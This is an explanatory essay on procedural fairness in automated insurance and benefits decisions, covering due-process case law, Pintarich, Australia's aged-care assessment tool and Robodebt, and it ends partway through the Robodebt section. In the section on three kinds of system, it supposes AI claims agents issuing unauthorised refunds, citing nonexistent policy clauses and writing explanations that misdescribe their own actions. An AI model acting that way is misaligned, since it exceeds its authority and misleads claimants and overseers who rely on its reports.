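# Procedural Fairness in Automated Claims and Benefits Decisions

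## What a fair procedure is and where the law requires one

Procedural fairness requires decision-makers to follow a proper process, whatever they decide. American constitutional lawyers call it due process, and lawyers in Britain, Australia and other Commonwealth countries call it natural justice. It matters most for adverse decisions, which refuse, reduce, delay, stop or reclaim money or services. For example, an insurer may turn down a claim, or a welfare office may end a benefit.

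Software now plays a part in many of these decisions. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, a minister told the British Parliament in March 2025 that automated processes at the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, had handled 44.46 million claims. Some programs only read scanned forms, while others refuse claims without any human review. The duties of procedural fairness developed around human officials, so applying them to software means asking what each duty is for.

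### One claim, six steps

Take an invented policyholder, Helen Brandt, who claims $6,000 from her home insurer after water ruins her kitchen floor. Her policy covers a pipe that bursts and excludes a leak that has run for more than fourteen days. The insurer's software recommends refusal, and the insurer refuses. Suppose the refusal is correct, because the pipe had dripped behind the wall for two months. The insurer could still have gone wrong at every step:

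1. Authority. The insurer's own rules reserve refusals above $5,000 for a senior claims handler. A junior handler signed this one.
2. Evidence. Nobody inspected the pipe. The software took the age of the house from a property database and inferred an old leak.
3. Criteria. The test in the policy is how long the leak ran. The software scored how closely the claim resembled claims that the insurer had refused before.
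4. Decision. The junior handler approved the refusal in a batch of eighty without opening the file.
5. Reasons. The insurer told Brandt that her policy did not cover the loss. It named no exclusion and no dates.
6. Appeal. When she complained, the insurer ran the same file through the same software.

An auditor who checked only results would pass this file, since the insurer owed Brandt nothing and paid her nothing. But the same process would also refuse a neighbour with an equally old house whose pipe burst that morning, and that refusal would be wrong. The neighbour would have no stated reason to dispute and no new reviewer to hear her.

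A fair procedure can also lead to a wrong result, though it makes one less likely. A careful handler can inspect the pipe, hear Brandt out, apply the right clause and explain the result, and still decide wrongly because a plumber misjudged the corrosion.

### Due process in the United States

How much procedural fairness the law requires depends on who is deciding. In the United States, the strictest rules apply to government. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid federal and state authorities to take a person's property without due process of law, and a benefit counts as property if a statute entitles the person to it.

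The U.S. Supreme Court gave benefits recipients their strongest procedural protection in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New Yorkers had lost welfare payments or were about to lose them. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his for refusing counselling for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use drugs. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed it with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the recipient was ineligible, the city sent a letter explaining why and allowed seven days to ask a higher official for a review. The recipient could send that official a written statement, but could not appear in person or question anyone. A full hearing was available only after the payments had stopped.

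The Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off a recipient's welfare. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a person wrongly cut off has nothing to live on while he waits, and that the search for food and rent leaves him less able to fight the bureaucracy. Officials had to give timely notice with detailed reasons and let the recipient present evidence and arguments orally, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial and to have taken no part in the decision under review. He had to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, and to state his reasons and the evidence he relied on. The Court did not require a trial, a full written opinion or a free lawyer.

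Brennan also explained why a written statement was not enough. Many recipients could not write effectively, and someone speaking can adjust their argument to what the decision-maker seems to find important. The caseworker could not speak for recipients either, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them. An online form with six tick-boxes and no free text has much the same defect as a written statement.

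Justice Hugo Black dissented, chiefly because he thought the majority was doing the legislature's work. He wrote that he would have had little objection to the opinion as a House committee report, but he found no basis for it in the words of the Constitution. He also worried about the cost. Some of the more than nine million people on the relief rolls were ineligible and too poor to repay anything, and the government would now have to keep paying them until it had held a hearing. He also complained that the majority had weighed competing interests without indicating how it would weigh them in later cases.

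Six years later it fell the other way. George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency read reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that he was no longer disabled, and invited him to respond in writing. He wanted a hearing of the *Goldberg* kind before the payments stopped. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, answered with a test that American courts still use. A court weighs:

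- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away wrongly, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. Eligibility for disability benefits does not depend on financial need, so the Court expected most recipients to have other resources, although it accepted that the wait for a final decision exceeded a year. The main question was medical, and doctors' reports are better evidence on medical questions than on disputes about honesty. The agency also let claimants see their files and respond to its tentative findings. On cost, Powell expected nearly everyone to demand a hearing if payments continued until then, and he warned that money spent on undeserving claimants might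 reduce what was left for deserving ones.

The parties disagreed about how often the system erred, citing reversal rates from 58.6% down to 3.3%. The 58.6% rate covers only people who appealed a reconsideration decision, while the 3.3% rate is an overall figure that counts the agency's decision as correct if the person gave up. Powell thought such figures relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could add new evidence as their cases proceeded.

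### The test as a sum

Powell wrote no equation, but his factors fit one. An additional safeguard is worth having when

L × (p₀ − p₁) > C

where L is the loss that a wrongful decision causes, p₀ the risk of such a decision under the existing procedure, p₁ the risk with the safeguard, and C the cost of the safeguard per case.

If a $6,000 annual benefit is at stake and a hearing cuts the risk of wrongful loss from 15% to 5%, the hearing saves an average of 0.10 × $6,000, or $600 a case. The agency should hold the hearing if it costs less than that.

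The third factor takes in more than the cost of the room and the hearing officer. Suppose that the $400 hearing takes two months to arrange and that payments continue meanwhile, at $500 a month. If 15% of the proposed terminations are wrong, 85% are right, so the agency pays ineligible people an average of $850 a case that it will probably never recover. The cost is now $1,250 and the hearing fails the test. (One could object that this $850 has gone to people with little money and not up in smoke. The Court counted it as a cost to the public all the same.)

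L is even harder to estimate. The $6,000 figure is right only if the person never gets the money back. Eldridge would have received back pay had he won, so he stood to lose only the use of the money while he waited. At 5% interest for a year, that loss is $300 and the hearing saves $30. But Brennan, dissenting from Powell's opinion, noted that according to the lawyers at oral argument, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after the benefits stopped, and parents and children slept in one bed. If the loss is put at $40,000, the same hearing saves $4,000, and the formula gives a court no way to choose between these figures.

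An average error rate can also obscure a much higher rate in a small group. Powell held that the rules should follow the generality of cases and not the rare exceptions, which is tolerable when errors are spread across recipients, but a software fault concentrates them. If a fault wrongly cuts off every recipient with an unusual feature shared by one recipient in a hundred, the average risk of error rises by less than one percentage point, while the risk for that group rises to 100%.

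An advantage of the sum is that it doesn't treat every case the same way. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators forget this when they require the same safeguards for every use of AI in benefits. An unemployment office might use AI to read scanned forms, to flag suspected fraud or to decide whole claims. A right to opt out of the form-reader would force the office to run two systems, and everyone would wait longer. Human decisions are also worse than people tend to assume. In 2022, nearly half of the denials in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, were wrong or lacked proper notice.

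For form-readers this seems clearly right. The harder cases are in the middle of the range, where software flags a claim or drafts a decision and a person signs it. If that person accepts the software's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias, the software has in effect decided the case, even though it appears only to assist. Martin and colleagues accept that agencies must guard against automation bias, and would test the person and the software together.

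### Respect as a reason for procedure

Under the *Mathews* test, a hearing matters only if it reduces errors, so one that never changed a result would have no value. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected within months of the decision that the U.S. Supreme Court had considered what procedures do for accuracy and ignored what they do for a person's dignity. Earlier, in *Goldberg*, the Court had given dignity some weight, describing the dignity and well-being of all persons as a basic commitment of the nation.

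Most of the evidence that people care about fair procedure comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who had dealt with the police or the courts judged them more by how fairly they had been treated than by whether they had won. In this and later work, Tyler traced the sense of fairness to four things: voice, the chance to tell one's side before the decision; neutrality, the open and consistent use of rules; respect, meaning courtesy and regard for a person's rights; and trust, the belief that the decision-maker is sincerely trying to do right. The Chicago residents were dealing with police officers and judges, so the findings apply to software only by analogy.

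In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, let others comment only afterward, and gave the rest no chance to comment. Students who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterward still rated it fairer than those who could not comment at all. So people value a hearing even when it cannot help them. A courteous chatbot with no power to change anything might therefore leave claimants fairly content, which makes customer satisfaction weak evidence that a procedure is fair.

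### Natural justice and good administration

Commonwealth courts imposed similar duties without a constitutional text, through two common law rules. Under the hearing rule, a decision-maker must tell a person the case against them and let them answer it before deciding. Under the bias rule, a decision-maker must not have a stake in the result or a closed mind, or appear to have either. In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), the House of Lords applied the hearing rule to a police authority that had dismissed its chief constable without hearing him. In *Kioa v West* (1985), the High Court of Australia applied it to officials who had ordered a family's deportation without letting them answer damaging allegations in the file. The rules bind public authorities generally, although a legislature can narrow them with clear words. Their requirements vary with the stakes, much as in *Mathews*.

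The bias rule is easier to apply to people than to programs, because a program has no financial interests or family ties. But the agency that sets the program's refusal threshold may well have a savings target, and a threshold that applies whatever the claimant argues is much like a decision-maker with a closed mind.

In the European Union, Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out a right to good administration, which includes impartial and timely handling, a hearing before any adverse individual measure, access to one's file, and reasons for the decision. The article binds the Union's own institutions and agencies. National authorities owe comparable duties under general principles of EU law when they apply that law, and under their own administrative law otherwise. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* compares how legal systems treat automated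 decisions and finds a common core of access to information, participation, reasoning that others can trace and understand, a way to contest the result, and human supervision. Countries differ a good deal in how far they take each of these.

### Private insurers

None of this ordinarily applies to Helen Brandt's insurer, because it is a private company. In *American Mfrs. Mut. Ins. Co. v. Sullivan*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist (1999) considered a Pennsylvania law that let workers' compensation insurers withhold payment for disputed medical treatment while a private panel reviewed whether it was reasonable and necessary. Injured workers argued that insurers owed them notice and a hearing first. The Court disagreed. The state allowed insurers to withhold payment but did not require it, so the choice was private and the Fourteenth Amendment did not apply, even though the state regulated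 insurers heavily. Justice John Paul Stevens added in a separate opinion that the state still had to provide a fair procedure for resolving the dispute, whichever side had started it.

Insurers get their procedural duties from state insurance law instead. Much of that law follows a template, the Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act. The template comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, and has no legal force until a legislature or regulator adopts it. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Unfair Claim Settlement Practices Act* (2025), the standards were part of a broader trade practices act from 1972 and became a separate act in 1990, and most states have adopted at least portions of them.

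Nebraska's version, which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces, gives a good idea of the content. Its list of unfair practices includes:

- knowingly misrepresenting facts or policy provisions to claimants;
- failing to respond reasonably promptly to communications about a claim;
- failing to adopt reasonable standards for prompt investigation;
- refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation;
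- failing to accept or deny coverage within a reasonable time after investigating;
- forcing people to sue by offering them far less than they go on to recover.

Most of these concern how the insurer handles the claim, and an insurer can commit several of them even when it owes nothing on the claim. But under the provision in FindLaw's *Unfair claims settlement practice; conduct prohibited*, an insurer breaks the law only if it acts flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the rules, or often enough to indicate a general business practice. A human adjuster who skips one inspection probably doesn't meet either condition, but an insurer that builds the omission into its software repeats it in every file and would struggle to argue that it was an isolated lapse.

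Claimants cannot sue under the Nebraska act, according to the law-firm blog Property Insurance Coverage Law. The state's insurance regulator enforces it. A policyholder who wants damages needs another legal basis, such as the law of bad faith, which in many states penalises unreasonable handling of a claim. Separate consumer rules on refunds and disputed charges apply to shops, airlines and payment companies.

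Washington State has gone further with rules that took effect on 18 October 2026. Insurers there may not deny a claim without an investigation or base that investigation solely on a database, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Updates Insurance Claims Handling Rules, Sets New Deadlines* (2026). They must explain a denial and identify the policy provisions behind it. The state also deleted the old language about frequency to make clear that a single unfair practice can break the law. In Washington, Brandt's insurer would have broken these rules by relying on the property database, even though it was right about the leak.

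In a model bulletin on AI, the NAIC (2023) told insurers that the claims act applies whatever method they use to reach or support a decision, and that their decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* reported that 24 states had adopted the bulletin by April 2025, and found little sign of enforcement at that point.

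### Three kinds of system

The duty most at risk depends on the kind of software. A rule-based system applies conditions written in advance, such as refusing a claim if the leak ran for more than fourteen days. It treats like cases alike, and an engineer can usually find the condition that produced a result. It fails in every case where the written condition misstates the law or the program has no field for a fact that matters. It is also poorly suited to decisions where the law tells an official to use judgment. British lawyers say an official fetters a discretion by following a fixed policy and refusing to consider exceptions, and Counsel expects claimants to challenge automated benefits decisions on that ground.

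A predictive model estimates something about a person from patterns in past data. Since about 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions has used one to score new requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, and staff review the requests that score above a threshold. The score reflects how people who resembled the claimant behaved, so it may be a good reason to look at her file, but it is not evidence that she lied. Problems arise when staff use the score in place of an investigation, or apply likelihood of fraud instead of the legal test of entitlement. A score such as 0.83 is also inadequate as a reason for a decision, because it gives the claimant nothing specific to rebut.

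An AI agent is a system built on a language model that communicates with people, consults records and takes actions through software tools. One agent may carry a claim through all six steps, so it can fail at any of them. It may issue an unauthorised refund, accept a date from the customer that it should have looked up, or cite a policy clause that does not exist. It may also treat two identical claims differently under the same rules, which a rule-based system will not do. Because it writes each explanation as new text, the explanation can be well written but misdescribe what the agent did.

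Many deployments mix the three. An agent might fetch a fraud score from a predictive model and then apply a written refund rule, and a person might approve the result. Finding the faulty step then requires the trace, the ordered record of the agent's messages, lookups and actions in the case. Without the trace, nobody can detect a false-pass, where the agent reaches the correct outcome but breaks a required procedure. Regulators have begun to treat unauthorised action as a hazard in its own right. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes proposed rules that would require insurers to keep testing their AI after deployment and maintain mechanisms to halt unauthorised actions.

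## Legal authority for a computer to decide

A public official has only the powers that the law gives. Statutes usually assign the power to decide a claim to a named office, whose holder may delegate it to staff. If somebody outside that chain decides, the decision has no legal force, however sensible it is. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a case in the Federal Court of Australia, Justice Kerr gave the example of a dog catcher who sends out a tax demand, which the recipient may safely ignore. (A private insurer such as Helen Brandt's is in a different position, since its limits on who may refuse a claim come mostly from its own rules.)

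Claimants benefit from this requirement because they know who must answer for the decision, and a court knows whom to order to make it again. It also limits an agency's freedom to reverse a decision, because an official who has used a power once often cannot use it again on the same question.

Because software is not an official, an agency that wants a program to decide claims needs either an authorised person who decides with the program's help or a statute under which the program's output counts as an official's decision.

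### Whether a decision needs a mental process

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest for late payment. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation had delegated the power to do so to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer named Celantano could exercise it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano wrongly believed that cancelling more than $75,000 required a more senior officer's approval.

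After speaking to Pintarich and the accountant, Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The software generated a letter, which went out before he had read it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including interest. The amount was about $318,000 less than the account showed. Pintarich gave the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had made a mistake, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used this power in 2014 and could not use it again.

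All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision generally needs both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had never considered whether to cancel the interest, because he thought he lacked the authority. So nobody had decided the question, and the tax office was free to decide it later. The majority accepted that this might look unfair, but they thought such mix-ups were unlikely to happen often and that an agency would usually need evidence before it could disown a letter.

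Kerr dissented, and much of his argument concerned where the two-part test came from. The majority had taken it from a case about a refugee tribunal, in which an adviser sent in new submissions on the same day that the tribunal member signed the decision. The court there had to settle whether the signature closed the matter. Nobody doubted that the member had thought about it. Kerr accepted the test as a description of what usually happens, but not as a way of identifying decisions in new circumstances. He pointed to a shire in Western Australia that received two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. By granting one it refused the other, whether or not anybody turned their mind to the refusal. (The majority replied that the facts of that case were peculiar and that it concerned a different issue.)

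Kerr would have judged the matter objectively, by asking whether the official's act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. That official has made a decision, though not the one he intended. Several Australian departments already relied on automated systems to decide in bulk, so Kerr thought that the expectation of human reasoning behind every decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and he doubted that cases like this one would stay rare. He also noted that the bank had lent money relying on a letter that the tax office was now free to disregard.

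Kerr's approach binds an agency to its software's mistakes, which can be expensive, but he applied it only where the official had authority and nothing alerted the recipient to an error. He also left open an argument that the tax office chose not to make, that Celantano had made a decision but an invalid one. Under the majority's approach, the less attention officials pay to their outgoing letters, the more easily the agency can disown them, which is a stranger result. An AI agent that writes each letter from scratch will produce more letters whose contents nobody intended, so the dissent looks stronger now than it did in 2018.

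The ruling stands, however. LegalWise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* records that Pintarich could not get the case before Australia's highest court. He had also tried to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on, but the judges refused to consider either argument because he had not raised it at trial.

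If a decision needs a mental process, as the ruling suggests, a claimant refused by a fully automated system could argue that nobody has decided her claim yet and ask for someone to do so. But claimants can usually appeal only against a "decision", so an agency could use the same reasoning to argue that she has nothing to appeal. The majority reduced this risk by accepting that the test may not apply to every issue.

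### Statutes that let a computer decide

Legislatures can avoid the problem with a deeming provision, a clause that treats a program's output as the decision of a named official. Kerr cited one from Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 has another. It lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and it treats those decisions as the department head's own. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make benefits decisions that belong to the minister.

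Under a clause like this, nobody has to show that a person thought about the case. The claimant has a decision to appeal against and an official who is responsible for it. But the clause establishes only who made the decision. The program must still meet every condition the statute would impose on a human, and an error in its rules is now legally the official's error. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (April 2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission therefore called for effective human oversight, transparency and review as well as clear legal authority.

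### The Integrated Assessment Tool

The investigation that the commissioners welcomed was into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which since November 2025 has determined how much government-funded care older Australians receive at home. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* describes how a trained assessor visits or calls and records the person's health, mobility and circumstances. The questions come from 11 separately validated instruments, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding classification, and another assigns a priority category for Support at Home, the government's home-care programme. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the classification algorithm as rules-based.

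Formally, a human still approves the outcome. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) assigns this job to assessment delegates, who exercise the powers that the Aged Care Act 2024 gives to an office called the System Governor. But in the department's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials treated the delegates as bound by the rules made under the Act. Even if everyone involved thinks a person needs the next classification up, the person gets the one that the answers produce. Liao reports that early guidance had promised assessors an override, but that the department removed it before the launch.

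Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, complained that the ban on overriding appeared in a departmental user guide, while the rule the guide cited didn't mention overriding. Senator Scarr sat on the committee that had examined the rules, and he said nobody had suggested to it that such guidelines would follow. This is a fair complaint about openness, but it doesn't give assessors a power to override. An official can depart from a classification fixed by the rules only if the law grants that power, and the rule's silence doesn't grant it. A claimant would also struggle to argue that the delegate had fettered a discretion, because the law gave the delegate none. She could dispute the answers the assessor entered or challenge the rules themselves.

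The department argues in its defence that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. This deserves some weight, because two assessors can disagree about the same person, and when a budget is fixed, giving more to one applicant makes another wait longer. Open Forum accepts that experts disagree even when they use good instruments. It objects that no study has checked whether the assessments predict the services people go on to need, and that the algorithm may award systematically less than experts would. It also argues that the errors of the 11 instruments compound, which would be true if the instruments tend to understate need, but random errors across many scores partly cancel out.

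On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to identify rapidly worsening cases as urgent. The pathway doesn't help people with other conditions that progress as quickly, but a general power to override the tool would, provided that the assessor noticed the error.

### What the review figures show

Liao reports 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the 2024–25 financial year. If the 989 requests were counted up to early June, when the department reported on its progress, the monthly rate rose about tenfold. Publicity may explain some of the increase.

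By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. Liao does not account for the other 65. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses, depends heavily on which cases one counts. It is 59% among the 224 requests that ended with the decision affirmed or changed, but 22% among all 606. The parties in *Mathews v. Eldridge* had a similar argument over whether to count people who gave up.

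Neither percentage is the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and many people with a good case never ask. The figures also don't show why the 132 succeeded. The reviewers presumably had to follow the same rules, so they may mostly have corrected wrong answers and rerun the algorithm. In that case, a review would fix an assessor's error about how far someone can walk, but not an algorithm that gives too little weight to walking.

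### The Ombudsman's findings and the response

According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, published findings on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the law gave them no authority to do so. The department had also not explained to the public how the answers in an assessment produced a result. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", but people had written its rules in advance, and it was opaque only because the department had not published enough about them. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman thought it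 unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments. One was to provide a route to review, explanations in plain language and published algorithms, and the other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

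The Ombudsman's findings concern only the procedure. He did not test whether the algorithm's output was clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong result.

In reply, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. According to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a release from The Nationals, an opposition party, officials had confirmed at a Senate hearing that the current algorithm had no live trial before its launch. Both statements can be true because, as the Ombudsman noted, the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

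The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation but did not accept it, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. According to Liao, an assessor in that process may revise the answers, but the algorithm still sets the classification.

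People with Disability Australia's *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments* reports that on 19 August the opposition Coalition, the Greens and crossbench senators backed a Senate motion calling on the government to abolish the tool. The motion does not bind the government, but a bill from Senator Anne Ruston would if it passed. The bill would let qualified assessors vary a result, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give a right of reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the algorithm's result was wrong. Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that in November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to allow an override. The committee found that flawed scoring was delaying care and forcing people into hospital or residential homes too early. The Inspector-General of Aged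 Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) had described similar harm but attributed it to the tool together with co-payments, higher prices and over-reliance on hardship processes, so it is hard to know how much of the harm the algorithm caused.

The government has since responded in part. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. The industry body Ageing Australia welcomed planned legislation that would allow human intervention when a result is "clearly incorrect". The most common kind of disagreement, though, is probably one in which an assessor believes someone belongs one classification higher, for reasons the questions do not capture. Such a case may be neither exceptional nor clearly incorrect, but a delegate could change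 the classification under the Ombudsman's proposal.

### When the law changes and the software does not

In aged care, neither the law nor the software gave officials any discretion. The Targeted Compliance Framework went wrong because its software and the law did not match on this point. Australia uses the framework to check that unemployed people on benefits attend appointments and look for work. Those who fail to do so face penalties, the most severe of which is cancellation of their payment.

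Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act contains the power to cancel a person's payment after a recorded failure. In 2022 Parliament amended the law so that officials had to consider the person's individual circumstances before deciding whether to cancel. According to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, did not update their systems. From April 2022 to July 2024 the software still went straight from the failure to the cancellation. It cancelled 964 payments this way, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025).

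The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. The deeming provision could make each cancellation the department head's own decision, but it could not make the cancellation lawful, because the department head was also obliged to consider the circumstances and neither a person nor the program had done so. The cancellations were unlawful even for people whose circumstances would have made no difference. Some of the 964 people would probably have lost their payments after proper consideration, but nobody can now say which.

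Faults like this are hard for an agency to detect because most monitoring looks for changes in what a system does, such as a jump in refusals or a run of failed transactions. Here the software kept behaving as it had before the law changed. As a precaution, an agency could keep a register that links each automated outcome to the section of the statute it is based on, and suspend the automation when that section changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) announced seven recommendations, including processes to ensure that decisions are lawful and that automation errors are corrected quickly. Both agencies accepted them.

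Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the agency has no discretion or margin of judgment. Under such a rule, the Australian amendment alone would have ended the legal power to cancel automatically. But the rule also prevents agencies from automating decisions where officials would almost always use their discretion the same way, or would use it in the claimant's favour.

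### Merit staffing in the United States

American federal law restricts who may decide benefits by regulating how states hire their staff. States run unemployment insurance and SNAP, the food assistance programme, largely with federal money, and Congress attaches conditions to it. Since 1940, the Social Security Act has required states to keep personnel standards "on a merit basis" in their unemployment agencies. The SNAP statute requires a merit system for the state "personnel utilized in undertaking such certification", meaning the staff who certify that households are eligible. In a merit system, the state hires people for their ability through open competition and may not dismiss them for their politics.

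Congress was worried about patronage, but later disputes were mostly about contractors. In 1997 the Clinton administration refused to let Texas hand eligibility decisions for food stamps (now SNAP) and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to private companies. The wording of the SNAP statute can be read in two ways when software makes the decision. It may regulate only the personnel a state chooses to use, and so not apply to a decision made without them, or it may rest on the assumption that personnel will always make the decision. Federal officials have leaned towards the second reading, treating the final eligibility decision as work for merit staff while states automate tasks such as data entry.

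Supporters see the rule as a protection for claimants. A contractor whose fee depends on speed or savings has a reason to refuse people, and a manager can set a program's threshold to meet a budget without anybody objecting. A civil servant with secure employment can object and testify about it afterwards.

Opponents reply that a computer program belongs to no political party, and that the merit-staffing rule makes people wait. When unemployment claims surged in 2020, state agencies could not hire quickly enough, and Congress temporarily let them use staff from outside the merit system. For someone with no income, a two-month delay is much like a refusal. Merit staff also make many mistakes, and they were in charge when so many SNAP denials were mishandled in 2022.

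Indiana's experience suggests that the rule protects people less than its supporters hope. In 2006 the state hired a group of companies led by IBM to run much of its welfare intake, while state employees kept the formal power to decide. Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that Indiana denied more than a million applications over three years, 54% more than in the previous three, often for a "failure to cooperate" that could be a single missing document. These figures don't show the denial rate, and a recession began midway through this period. The employees who signed the denials had legal authority, but they worked from files that others had assembled.

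As a compromise, software could approve claims that plainly meet the conditions, while only merit staff could refuse claims. Most applicants would get their money sooner, and staff would have more time for people whose claims might be refused. The state would have to accept some improper payments, since a fraudulent claim can appear to meet the conditions. Reviewing possible refusals would be a better use of merit staff than confirming every result, but they would need the power to overrule the software, which Australia's assessment delegates lack.

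## Checking the evidence before refusing, stopping or reclaiming a payment

An official with full authority to decide a claim can still get the facts wrong, or never look for them. Under the law, the official should therefore make inquiries before an adverse decision and have evidence that logically supports the findings. In most civil and administrative matters, a fact need only be more likely than not, though courts expect better evidence for a serious accusation such as fraud, which also requires intent to deceive.

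### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Someone who applies for a benefit usually has to show that she qualifies. If the agency later wants to stop the benefit or reclaim past payments, it generally has to show that she didn't qualify, because it is now the one asking for a change. Australian courts avoid referring to a formal burden in these cases, but they reach much the same result by asking what the statute requires the official to be satisfied of.

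Data matching can reverse the burden of proof without any change in the law. An agency compares its records with another body's, finds a difference and writes to the person for an explanation. This is reasonable, because she probably knows better than anyone what she earned, and the law often obliges her to answer. But if she doesn't answer and the agency treats her silence as confirmation of a debt, its only evidence is the original difference and an unanswered letter.

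Agencies argue that a claimant should produce her payslips because she has them, which is reasonable for last month's pay. But she may have thrown away payslips from five years ago, and the employer may have closed. The agency can often compel a bank or an employer to hand over records that she can only ask for.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It looked for people who had received too much benefit by comparing the income they had reported to the benefits office, Centrelink, with their pay in tax office records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered much longer periods. Justice Murphy described how the system dealt with this in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021):

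1. The system took a person's pay from the tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period.
2. It compared this average with the income that the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the two differed, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the income by a deadline, and warned that it would otherwise use the tax figures.
4. If the person sent nothing, or too little, it assumed that the earlier reports were wrong and that the pay had been the same every fortnight.
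5. It recalculated the benefit on that assumption and demanded the difference.

For example, a fruit packer might earn A$2,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose her job, and spend the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. She reports this correctly. Her tax records show A$33,800, dated across the whole year, so the system divides by 26 and gets A$1,300 a fortnight. In this example, the benefit is A$530 a fortnight and people with incomes above A$1,050 a fortnight get nothing, which is close to the real rules of the time.

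| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,600 | A$0 |
| Pay after averaging | A$1,300 | A$1,300 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$530 |
| Benefit due at the averaged pay | A$0 | A$0 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$530 |

The system demands 13 × A$530, or A$6,890, from someone who owes nothing.

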